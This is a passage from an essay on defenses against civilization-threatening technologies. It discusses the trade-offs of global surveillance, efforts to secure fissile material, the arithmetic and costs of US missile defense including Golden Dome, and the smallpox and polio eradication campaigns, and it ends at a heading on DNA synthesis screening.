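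Many of Bostrom's critics pass judgment on universal surveillance. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat planetary surveillance as the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking can lead. Ćirković answers that Bostrom's measures are proportional to the threat. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, warn that AI-powered mass surveillance would undermine the foundations of democratic societies, and they call for bans on facial recognition and strict limits on how long anyone may keep personal data. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the benefits against the drawbacks and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea at present.

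Tabarrok makes the most direct challenge, arguing that a global surveillance state might increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. States have come closer than anyone else to devastation on Bostrom's scale. By Tabarrok's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world state would want a nuclear arsenal and powerful AI to keep itself in power, and it would have reason to suppress any invention that threatened its position, including antidotes. Bostrom's best answer is that if a frightened government would otherwise build such a system during a crisis, a careful project begun in calmer times might make tyranny less likely.

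The disagreement comes down to three quantities that nobody knows. Let p be the chance that a Type-1 vulnerability devastates civilization if there is no surveillance, e the share of that risk that surveillance would remove, and q the chance that surveillance would itself lead to a comparable disaster. Surveillance lowers the total risk only if, roughly,

p × e > q

With p at 10 per cent and e at one half, q has to be below 5 per cent. Coverage strongly affects e. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, a system that covered nine-tenths of humanity would still save many cities. Against a pathogen that needs only one release, a few holdout states could push e close to zero while q stayed much the same, so the countries that joined would risk despotism for almost no protection.

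## Guarding nuclear material and shooting down missiles

Bostrom's imagined nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, but a real one needs fissile material, which is scarce. Defenders can therefore try to keep that material from attackers. They can also try to shoot down a weapon after it is launched. The United States has spent heavily on both approaches. It paid other countries to secure their bomb material or give it up, which required the consent of dozens of governments. It has also tried for decades to build a system that can shoot down missiles, the clearest example of a technical defense that one state can build alone.

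### Why a bomb needs kilograms

When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the atom releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. Once the lump reaches a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction sustains itself. For a bare sphere, the critical mass is about 10 kilograms of plutonium or 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Bomb designers need less if they surround the metal with a material that reflects neutrons or compress it with explosives. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the cruder Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium.

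*Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes fissile materials as essential to every type of nuclear explosive. They are hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a bomb-maker has to raise that share to around 90 per cent, usually with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from reactors, and a bomb-maker has to separate it chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel. A small group could hardly build either kind of plant, especially in secret, so it would have to steal or buy material that a state had made. Defense is possible because governments can guard a limited number of buildings instead of watching eight billion people.

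Those buildings hold a lot of material, however. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. That would be enough for about 120,000 bombs at 25 kilograms of uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium each, which are roughly the amounts international inspectors use. A thief would need to steal only about one part in 50,000 of the uranium to make one bomb.

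### Paying other countries to give it up

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons and material were spread across several new countries that could barely pay their guards. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program and related efforts later paid for fences, cameras, radiation detectors and proper inventories, and for dismantling missiles and bombers. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

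Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs, in a poorly guarded metal plant. Its government told American diplomats about the material and agreed to give it up. In the autumn of 1994, an American team spent several weeks packing the uranium into containers. Military aircraft flew it to Delaware, and trucks took it to Tennessee. Kazakhstan received money and aid in return.

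The largest purchase began in 1993, when Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons and sell it to the United States as power-station fuel. Deliveries continued until 2013. For much of that time, about a tenth of American electricity came from former Soviet warheads.

If a thief needs only one badly guarded site, security against nuclear theft is a weakest-link problem, and a rich country has good reason to pay for better security at its poorer neighbors' sites. Removing the material works even better, because a country with no bomb material has none to steal.

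But even an actor that could pay for nearly everything needed the host country's consent. In 2009, Libya held up the removal of its last highly enriched uranium for about a month over a diplomatic grievance. Belarus promised in 2010 to give up its stock, then suspended the arrangement the next year after the United States imposed sanctions. South Africa kept about 200 kilograms from its former weapons program despite American requests. Russia, which had by far the most material to protect, ended most of the joint security work at the end of 2014, as relations collapsed over Ukraine.

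### Fuel that is useless for bombs

Reactor conversion comes closer to a purely technical defense. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors around the world with highly enriched uranium. Scientists used the reactors to produce intense neutron beams for experiments and to make medical isotopes. With ordinary, less enriched fuel, the same core would hold too little uranium-235 to run properly.

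In 1978, the American government began developing denser fuels to solve this problem. These fuels pack more uranium into the same space, so the core holds enough uranium-235 even though that isotope makes up less than 20 per cent of the uranium. A bomb made from such uranium would need hundreds of kilograms and would be impractical to build. The United States and its partners have since converted more than 100 reactors and isotope plants to such uranium or confirmed that they had shut down.

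A thief who breaks into a converted reactor gets nothing useful for a bomb, however careless the guards are. A single laboratory could develop the fuel for everyone, but each operator still had to install it, and each government had to license it and send the old fuel away. The new fuel made this much easier to accept because a university could keep its reactor. Some operators still held out over cost or performance, or because no suitable fuel existed for their design. Germany, a wealthy country without nuclear weapons, declared 0.42 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in research reactors for 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

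### Fewer countries, but large stocks

In the early 1990s, about 50 countries had weapons-usable nuclear material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's latest security index (NTI, 2023) lists only 22 with a kilogram or more, which leaves far fewer places for a thief to try. However, most of the countries that gave up their material had only small amounts, and the states with nuclear weapons still hold most of the world's stock.

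Some of the stocks are growing. Russia's declared civilian plutonium rose from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes in 2024. The United Kingdom stored 140.9 tonnes, of which Japan owned almost 22. China had not submitted a declaration for any year since 2016. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median security score of countries with the material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 index, the first fall since the index began. Eight countries, including Russia, Pakistan and North Korea, had enlarged their stockpiles.

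No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb. The largest publicly known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in 1994, were about 3 kilograms each. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many people seriously tried to get the material, so it is impossible to tell how much guarding it has helped. Guarding material also doesn't protect against a government that makes its own and puts the bomb on a missile.

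### From Reagan's shield to Golden Dome

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, explored lasers, particle beams and, later, thousands of small interceptors in orbit. In 1985, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze proposed that a defense should be able to survive an attack on itself, and that adding to it should cost less than overcoming it. No design met both conditions, and the government ended the program in 1993 after spending about $30 billion.

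A 1972 treaty strictly limited both superpowers' missile defenses. The United States withdrew from it in 2002 and hurried to deploy a smaller system meant mainly to stop North Korean missiles. That system now has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates that the country has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957. The panel concludes that no system developed so far has proved effective against realistic attacks by intercontinental missiles.

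President Donald Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025 by ordering a defense against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. The program is now called Golden Dome. That May, Trump presented a plan to complete it within three years for $175 billion, and spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat (quoted in Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*).

Golden Dome is meant to attack a missile at several points in its flight. The boost phase, while the engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. A warhead flying from North Korea to the United States then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and its final descent through the atmosphere takes less than a minute. Interceptors in orbit would attack during the boost phase, and interceptors on land and at sea would attack later. A shared network of sensors and computers would direct them all.

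General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has set a narrower priority than Trump's. In September he said it was to defend against a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing equipment. The second, due in 2035, adds newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

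Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would meet the requirements of Trump's order. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so the gap does not measure an overrun. The Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design, which makes Guetlein's figure hard to check.

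Golden Dome's immediate problem is money. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the program had committed all of the nearly $25 billion Congress gave it in 2025, and that officials still expected a first working capability by the summer of 2028. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. Senators who oversee defense spending objected, proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead, and demanded an independent cost estimate. Guetlein had warned in August that the uncertainty put the program at risk.

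### Ten warheads

Suppose an enemy fires W warheads, the defender fires m interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a chance p of hitting, independently of the rest. A warhead gets through only if all m interceptors miss, so the chance that none gets through is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ᵂ

With ten warheads and an even chance of a hit, the results are:

| Interceptors per warhead | Total fired | Chance that a given warhead gets through | Chance that none of the ten gets through |
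|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 2 | 20 | 25 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 4 | 40 | 6 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 7 | 70 | 0.8 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent |

Firing four interceptors at each of ten warheads gives the country only a slightly better than even chance of stopping them all. Raising that chance to 99 per cent takes ten interceptors per warhead, or 100 in all, and the United States has 44.

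An even chance is close to the system's test record, which the American Physical Society's panel counts as 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999. Those tests were easier than a war would be. Only two used targets that imitated warheads from intercontinental missiles, and the testers scheduled every successful test for a time when the sun would light up the target. The testers have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

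The defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, this would take about two interceptors per warhead on average instead of ten. But it requires sensors that can confirm a hit and enough time for several attempts, and the American Physical Society notes that nobody has tested the present system in this way.

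### Decoys and shared faults

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons that look like warheads, or hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. The missile's discarded parts also make the warhead harder to pick out.

If each of the ten warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender sees 100 possible targets. Firing ten interceptors at each would take 1,000. If the defender has only 100 and spreads them evenly, each warhead faces a single interceptor, and the chance of stopping all ten falls from 99 per cent to about one in a thousand. Current interceptors cost about $70 million each, while a balloon decoy costs very little. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

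The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another. That will be wrong if they all share a faulty part or rely on a radar that has picked out the wrong object. Suppose such a fault makes every interceptor miss in one attack out of ten, and otherwise the odds are as before. Ten interceptors per warhead then give an 89 per cent chance of complete success, and adding more cannot raise it above 90 per cent.

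An enemy could also create a shared fault deliberately. One nuclear explosion 400 kilometers up would electrically charge a region of thin air more than 400 kilometers across, which would block the long-range radars that track warheads. The panel thinks North Korea could do this.

The panel quotes the Pentagon's testing director, who judged that the present system could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple decoys. The panel agrees that the system may have some capability against the simplest attacks, but expects its effectiveness in battle to be low.

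### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting a missile during its boost phase would avoid the decoy problem, because the missile has not yet released its warhead or its balloons. But an interceptor has to reach the missile within a few minutes. Interceptors therefore have to be stationed in low orbits, and because they keep circling the Earth, most of them are too far away when a missile takes off.

The panel estimates that at least 400 interceptors would need to be in orbit for one to be within reach of a single liquid-fueled North Korean missile. Ten such missiles launched together would require about 4,000. North Korea's newer solid-fueled missile burns for about 170 seconds instead of 289, which raises the requirement for ten missiles to 16,000. If commanders wanted 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, they would need 36,000. These figures don't include defending Alaska and some northern cities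 elsewhere in the United States, which would require more interceptors.

CBO's design has 7,800 orbital interceptors, also meant to stop ten missiles launched almost at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the estimate at length, puts the cost of this layer alone at $743 billion. Thin air at those altitudes drags the interceptors down after about five years, so the government would have to buy roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years.

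An attacker can add a missile for about $20 million, and the American Physical Society's panel calculates that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to keep up. The defense therefore clearly fails Nitze's test. The panel says cheaper rockets and mass-produced satellites might cut the defender's costs by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of 100 to 1. Cheaper rockets alone would help very little, because CBO already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5 per cent of its cost estimate for the orbital layer.

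### What a partial shield is worth

Supporters reply that a shield does not have to be perfect. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, wants defenses that can also deter or defeat small attacks meant to frighten Americans and influence their government. Against one missile without decoys, four interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting, would succeed 94 per cent of the time. An enemy hoping to intimidate the United States with a single strike could not count on the missile getting through. To be confident, the enemy would have to fire many missiles and risk a much larger retaliation.

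Trachtenberg (2025) recounts in *Defending America* that American governments long limited their missile defenses to threats from small states, and that the Obama administration expected Russia and China to become more cooperative. Supporters of a larger shield no longer consider that a safe assumption.

The 52 per cent figure also understates the value of a partial defense. The harm is additive, so each interception saves lives. If ten warheads would each kill a million people, four interceptors per warhead reduce expected deaths from ten million to about 600,000. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, around half failed on their own, and the defenders stopped perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. People reasonably called this a success, because the missiles that got through carried conventional explosives and did little damage. If the missiles had carried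 nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would have resulted in a catastrophe, though a smaller one than with no defense.

The supporters' case is therefore strong for one or two crude missiles and weakens as the attacker adds missiles and decoys. It also depends on the enemy caring about failure or retaliation. Governments usually do, and although the apocalyptic residual may not, its members are unlikely to own an intercontinental missile.

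### How rivals respond

Critics argue that a shield encourages rivals to build more weapons. A country that relies on retaliation has to be sure that enough of its missiles would survive a first strike and get past the defense. Weapons take a decade or more to develop, so planners prepare for the shield their opponent might have in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst. The buildup can therefore start long before the shield protects anyone.

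The American Physical Society's panel considers fear of missile defenses one important reason the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. More recently, Russian President Vladimir Putin announced several weapons designed to evade American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. American officials report that Chinese planners also cite missile defense to justify work on decoys and maneuvering warheads.

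These governments have other reasons to want more weapons, so nobody can say how much of the growth a smaller American program would have prevented. CBO says Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the forces they already have, but might still expand those forces to be sure of keeping that ability. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so no treaty now prevents such an expansion.

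Orbital interceptors would cause particular alarm because they could also destroy satellites, and because a system that covers North Korea would also cover parts of China. To stop many North Korean missiles, the United States would have to fire interceptors over Chinese territory, and some of the debris would land in China or Russia. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, responded to such worries by saying that a government has a responsibility to protect its citizens from emerging threats. That is a good reason to want missile defense, but other governments may still react to it.

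### Ways around the shield

The United States needed Kazakhstan's consent to secure the uranium there, but it needs no other country's consent to build Golden Dome. The shield would protect only the territory the United States chose to cover, and only against weapons that arrive by missile. Even a state with long-range missiles could instead use an underwater drone or fire a short-range missile from a ship near the coast. Interceptors also could not stop a bomb that someone smuggled into a city by truck or built there from stolen uranium.

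## Eradicating smallpox and polio

Eradicating a disease protects every country, including those that did nothing to help, whereas a missile shield protects only the country that builds it. Eradication is also economists' standard example of a weakest-link problem, because one country where the disease still spreads can reinfect all the others. The world has eradicated one human disease, smallpox, and has been trying to eradicate polio since 1988. New technology helped both campaigns, mainly by making it cheaper and easier for each country to do its part.

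### How many people need the vaccine

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads with a number called R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 5, one case leads to 5 more, those lead to 25, and so on. Suppose health workers vaccinate a share p of the population, and the vaccine works in a share e of the people who get it. A share p × e is then immune, and the average number of people each case infects falls to

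R = R0 × (1 − p × e)

The outbreak dies out if R is below 1, which requires

p > (1 − 1/R0) / e

With an R0 of 5 and a vaccine that is 95 per cent effective, the vaccination threshold is 84 per cent. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox Eradication*, gives smallpox an R0 of three to six, which puts the threshold between 70 and 88 per cent. People who remain susceptible benefit too, because infected people meet too few others they can infect, and the disease stops spreading before it reaches most of them.

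Within one country, vaccination is therefore a threshold problem, and some people can stay out. Between countries it is a weakest-link problem. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, assumes a perfectly effective vaccine and writes the condition for eradication as

min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/R0

where pᵢ is the vaccinated share in country i. If people all over the world mixed evenly, only the global average would matter, and high coverage in Sweden could make up for low coverage in India. But most people meet their neighbors far more often than they meet foreigners, so the disease survives wherever local coverage is too low. From there it can travel. After Botswana eliminated smallpox, the disease came back from South Africa.

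A country can still protect itself by vaccinating its own people indefinitely, like a landowner on Hirshleifer's island who builds a dike around all of their land. The United States kept vaccinating long after smallpox had disappeared there, at a cost of about $150 million a year.

### Better vaccine, a forked needle and a new strategy

Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protected people against smallpox, but smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed, and the malaria campaign alone cost more than $2.5 billion. When the Soviet Union proposed a smallpox campaign in 1958, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed but gave it little money. In 1966 they approved a ten-year plan with a budget of $2.4 million a year, by a margin of two votes.

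One obstacle was the old liquid vaccine, which spoiled in the heat and in Africa often worked in fewer than half the people who received it. If e is 0.5 and R0 is 5, the formula gives a threshold of 160 per cent, which no campaign can reach. This helps explain why smallpox kept spreading in India and in West and Central Africa even after health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people, a puzzle that Breman (2021) describes in *Smallpox*.

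In the 1950s, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London developed a practical way to freeze-dry smallpox vaccine so that it survived for more than a month at 37°C. Few laboratories used the method properly. In 1967, no more than a tenth of the vaccine in use in countries with smallpox met WHO standards. The eradication campaign wrote a production manual, sent experts to teach the method, and had laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands test the vaccine. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* reports that within six years, developing countries were making more than 80 per cent of the acceptable freeze-dried vaccine.

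The forked needle made the vaccine easier to give. Benjamin Rubin, of the American company Wyeth, adapted it from a sewing needle so that it held a drop of vaccine between two prongs. It used a quarter of the normal dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and vaccinate 500 people a day.

The third change was to look for cases instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. During the Nigerian civil war, the American doctor Bill Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone in eastern Nigeria, so he vaccinated the families and close contacts of people with smallpox. The outbreaks there disappeared. The campaign turned this into a routine called ring vaccination. Workers isolated each patient at home, brought food, and hired a guard to keep the patient from leaving. They then vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill and everyone living within five kilometers.

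Ring vaccination applies the arithmetic behind the 84 per cent threshold to the hundreds of people around an outbreak instead of the millions across a country. If each case would infect five people, workers have to prevent more than 80 per cent of those infections. If half the population is already immune, each case would infect only 2.5 people, and preventing more than 60 per cent is enough. Workers also have to act quickly. In *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004) used a mathematical model and found that vaccinating direct contacts can contain an epidemic if doctors diagnose cases rapidly, though even a successful effort may take a long time.

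Most of the work was finding smallpox cases. In Bangladesh, health offices had been reporting fewer than 5 per cent of them. In India, about 130,000 health workers took part in each search, visiting every village, and eventually every house, over ten days. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search. In Indonesia, workers went to schools and showed pupils a picture of a child with smallpox, because children between 8 and 12 usually knew which houses had the disease.

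*Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with the American doctor who led the campaign, ranks the heat-stable vaccine as even more critical than ring vaccination. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi got rid of smallpox with good vaccine before they set up any system for finding and containing cases.

All three changes lowered the cost of taking part (c in Varian's model) and let governments with few doctors and no refrigerators succeed. They did not reduce the number of countries that had to succeed.

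### A very good investment that few wanted to make

The Center for Global Development estimates that the smallpox campaign cost $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. The countries that had smallpox paid about $200 million and international donors paid $98 million. The center also estimates that every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed, because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease.

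Barrett's *Eradication versus control* estimates that the world gained about $1.35 billion a year. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a permanent gain of that size is worth $45 billion today, or 450 times the $100 million that international donors gave. Including the other countries' $200 million lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1, and Barrett's earlier paper put it at 90 to 1.

Even when eradicating a disease is worthwhile for the world as a whole, some countries may not do their part. Barrett distinguishes two situations in which this can happen because no country would eliminate the disease alone. Suppose it would cost the last infected country $20 million to eliminate the disease. If the country would gain $30 million, it has good reason to act once every other country has eliminated the disease, and governments only need to assure one another that they will all do so. Economists call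 this a coordination game. If the last country would gain only $5 million, it will prefer not to eliminate the disease, even if the rest of the world would gain billions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and someone has to compel or pay the country to act. Success elsewhere makes the dilemma worse, because fewer infections then arrive from abroad and the last country has less to fear from the disease.

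WHO cannot compel anyone, but a rich country has a selfish reason to pay. Even after eliminating a disease at home, it has to keep vaccinating until the disease disappears everywhere, so it gains nothing directly from better control in a poor country. For the United States, saving $150 million a year forever was worth about $5 billion, or 50 times the entire international contribution. It would have gained far more than it spent even if it had paid that whole contribution itself. Financing was thus close to a best-shot problem, which one willing country could solve, although elimination remained a weakest-link problem.

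In practice, the campaign was short of money until the end. The United States gave the most, but the campaign met its needs only because other countries, especially Sweden, gave more than expected. For the first seven years, cash contributions from all donors totaled less than $200,000 a year. Barrett suggests that the United States hoped others would pay, or thought they ought to because they would benefit too. The savings were also spread so thinly among taxpayers that nobody lobbied hard for them. The theory is right about who had reason to pay, but it predicts much larger contributions than the campaign received.

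### The last cases

Most of the poor countries that still had smallpox wanted to get rid of it. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, for an extra cost of only $17 million, and had already tried and failed on its own. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to succeed without help. Foreign money and experts could supply much of what was missing, and between 1967 and 1973 the number of countries with continuous transmission fell from 31 to five.

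Even so, outsiders could work only where governments and communities let them. Indian officials had to agree to give up mass vaccination, which they trusted, for a strategy that would expose thousands of unreported outbreaks. Ethiopia was in a civil war. Nomads carried the disease across the Ogaden desert into Somalia, where officials refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. When relations between the two countries broke down, the campaign had to move its staff from one to the other.

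Workers in Somalia eventually found and contained more than 3,000 cases. Ali Maow Maalin, who fell ill in the port of Merca in October 1977, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally. WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Henderson thought any of several obstacles could have stopped the campaign, and that chance events had helped remove some of them.

The two superpowers could not have overcome all of these obstacles by force, but they also did not have to fight each other over eradication. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* attributes part of the success to eradication serving the separate interests of both the United States and the Soviet Union. A campaign against a weapon that one of them wanted to keep would not have had this advantage.

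### Why polio is harder

The global polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000. It has reduced cases by more than 99.9 per cent and eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus. The number of countries where wild virus had never stopped spreading fell from 20 in 2000 to three in 2014, and is now two, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The campaign has had far more money than the smallpox campaign and better means of communication, but the disease itself is harder to find and to stop:

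| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Infections without symptoms | No known spread from them | Very common, and contagious |
| Diagnosis | A rash that most people recognize | A laboratory test |
| Vaccine doses | One | Several |
| Vaccine in hot countries | Keeps for a month without refrigeration | Needs refrigeration |

Silent infections are the main reason that ring vaccination, the strategy used against smallpox, works poorly against polio. Only about one poliovirus infection in 200 causes paralysis, so by the time a doctor sees a paralyzed child, the virus may already have passed through hundreds of people who never felt ill. Health workers cannot identify these people in order to vaccinate those around them. In Sudan, the virus once circulated undetected for as long as five years. Polio campaigns therefore have to vaccinate whole populations of children repeatedly. Pakistan's next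 national campaign, from 12 to 18 December 2026, aims to reach more than 45 million children.

Eradication is harder still when each child needs several doses. If, for example, each dose protected half of the children who were not yet immune, e would be 50 per cent after one dose and 94 per cent after four. A family that accepts one visit from a vaccinator may refuse the next three, or may have moved away.

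The most widely used polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks. It contains live, weakened poliovirus, and health workers can give it as drops. This virus can spread to other children, which helps to immunize some who missed the drops. But where many children are unvaccinated, it can keep spreading and changing until it causes paralysis again. Low coverage therefore allows the wild virus to persist and new outbreaks to start from the vaccine. An injected vaccine made from killed virus avoids this risk, but Henderson put its price per dose at no less than 20 times that of the drops. It also requires trained staff and does not spread to unvaccinated children in crowded slums.

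Henderson also pointed out that rich countries were the most worried about polio when the campaign began. In most developing countries, it did not rank among the 20 or 25 worst health problems. In Varian's terms, the countries with the most work left had a lower v for polio than for smallpox, which many of them greatly feared.

### Polio in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories and health agencies confirm some polio cases months late, so the totals keep changing. In February 2026, WHO's director-general reported 41 wild polio cases for 2025, down from 99 in 2024, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026). The true figure was at least 50, because Pakistan had already reported 29 cases by October 2025 and Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) gives a final total of 21 for Afghanistan.

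Afghanistan had 42 polio cases in 2026 by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Health officials there blamed the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan was doing much better, with ten cases by late November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Together the two countries had already passed 50 cases again, so the rise in Afghanistan had roughly canceled out the progress in Pakistan.

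Polio outbreaks that began with the vaccine paralyze more children than the wild virus does. *Research Progress Towards Poliovirus Virus-like Particle Vaccines* reports that by 22 October 2025, 13 countries had reported 151 cases that year from the most common vaccine-derived type, about four times the number of wild cases. The vaccine-derived cases were concentrated in places such as northern Nigeria, Yemen and south-central Somalia, where few children have had all their doses.

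War and distrust keep vaccinators out of many of these places. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that health officials found no wild virus in Nigeria in 2015 and expected to certify Africa free of it by 2017. But areas held by insurgents had almost no surveillance, and the virus turned up again in August 2016. *Seroprevalence of Poliovirus Types 1, 2, and 3 Among Children* lists reluctance to accept the vaccine, displaced and mobile families, remote settlements and insecurity among the reasons the virus persists in Pakistan.

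Obtaining consent can mean persuading a single household. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes an influential man in northern Nigeria who refused the vaccine, partly because he suspected foreigners of using it to reduce the local population. Community workers asked a respected Islamic leader from a nearby community to speak with him. The man agreed after several days of conversation, something no improvement in the vaccine would have achieved.

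Funding for the remaining work is shrinking. Donors pledged about $1.9 billion in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, but two months later Bukhari (2026), in *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, still listed funding gaps among the threats to eradication. The United Kingdom has since decided to end its direct funding of the campaign. Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, reports that doctors warn that falling vaccination rates and more frequent detection of the virus in sewers have raised the risk of an outbreak.

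In 2004, Barrett cited an American health official's 1998 testimony that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million for the United States. On those figures, paying to complete eradication was still in rich countries' interest. But the savings begin only when vaccination stops, and each year of delay adds to the cost of eradication.

### After eradication

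Once the last person had recovered from smallpox, no country had to keep up its efforts to stay free of the natural disease. The United States ended routine vaccination in the early 1970s, and almost all other countries had followed by the early 1980s. Ending vaccination saved the money that made eradication such a good investment, but it also left populations susceptible again. Today hardly anyone under 40 has had the vaccine, and the protection of many older people has faded.

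The smallpox virus still exists in laboratories, though the number known to hold it fell from 76 to six by 1980 and is now two, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. In 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the same building. Researchers have since rebuilt horsepox, a related virus that seems to have died out in nature, and Breman notes the concern that a terrorist could rebuild smallpox too.

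One actor could therefore undo what dozens of countries achieved together. Having eradicated smallpox once, countries must prevent its deliberate release every year from then on. If the yearly chance of a release were only 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be 22 per cent. The yearly figure is illustrative, and the real chance may be much lower because very few people have the skills to make and release the virus, but eradication does not reduce it. Polio would pose the same problem if the campaign succeeded and countries stopped vaccinating.

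Governments could restore immunity by vaccinating everyone again, but the traditional smallpox vaccine kills about one in every million people who receive it for the first time. Vaccinating 300 million Americans against an attack that may never come could cause about 300 deaths. When the United States vaccinated more than 400,000 military recruits after the attacks of 2001, 37 developed heart problems. A newer vaccine appears safer, but vaccinating the whole world would still give up most of the savings from eradication.

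Stockpiles are a compromise. The United States stores several smallpox vaccines and a drug, tecovirimat, and WHO keeps an emergency supply of vaccine for other countries. After an attack, health workers could go back to ring vaccination. If R0 is 5 and 70 per cent of people are susceptible, each case would infect 3.5 others on average, so ten cases would lead to 35 new ones in the first round of transmission and about 430 in the third. To shrink the outbreak, workers would have to prevent more than 71 per cent of infections. They would have a much better chance with 35 patients than with 430, so doctors who have never seen smallpox would need to recognize it quickly.

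A vaccine stockpile requires much less cooperation from other countries than eradication does. One government can buy enough vaccine for its own population without anyone's agreement, and a rich one could buy enough to share. If the vaccine reached people in time, a release would cause separate outbreaks instead of one worldwide epidemic, and the harm would be closer to additive. To use the vaccine, each affected country would still need people to find patients, trace their contacts and persuade those contacts to accept it, as in the 1970s.

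Smallpox is also an unusually favorable case for this defense, because the vaccine already exists and patients are easy to identify. A government cannot stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has studied. It would need protection that works against unknown pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, or a way to keep attackers from making the pathogen, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

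## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

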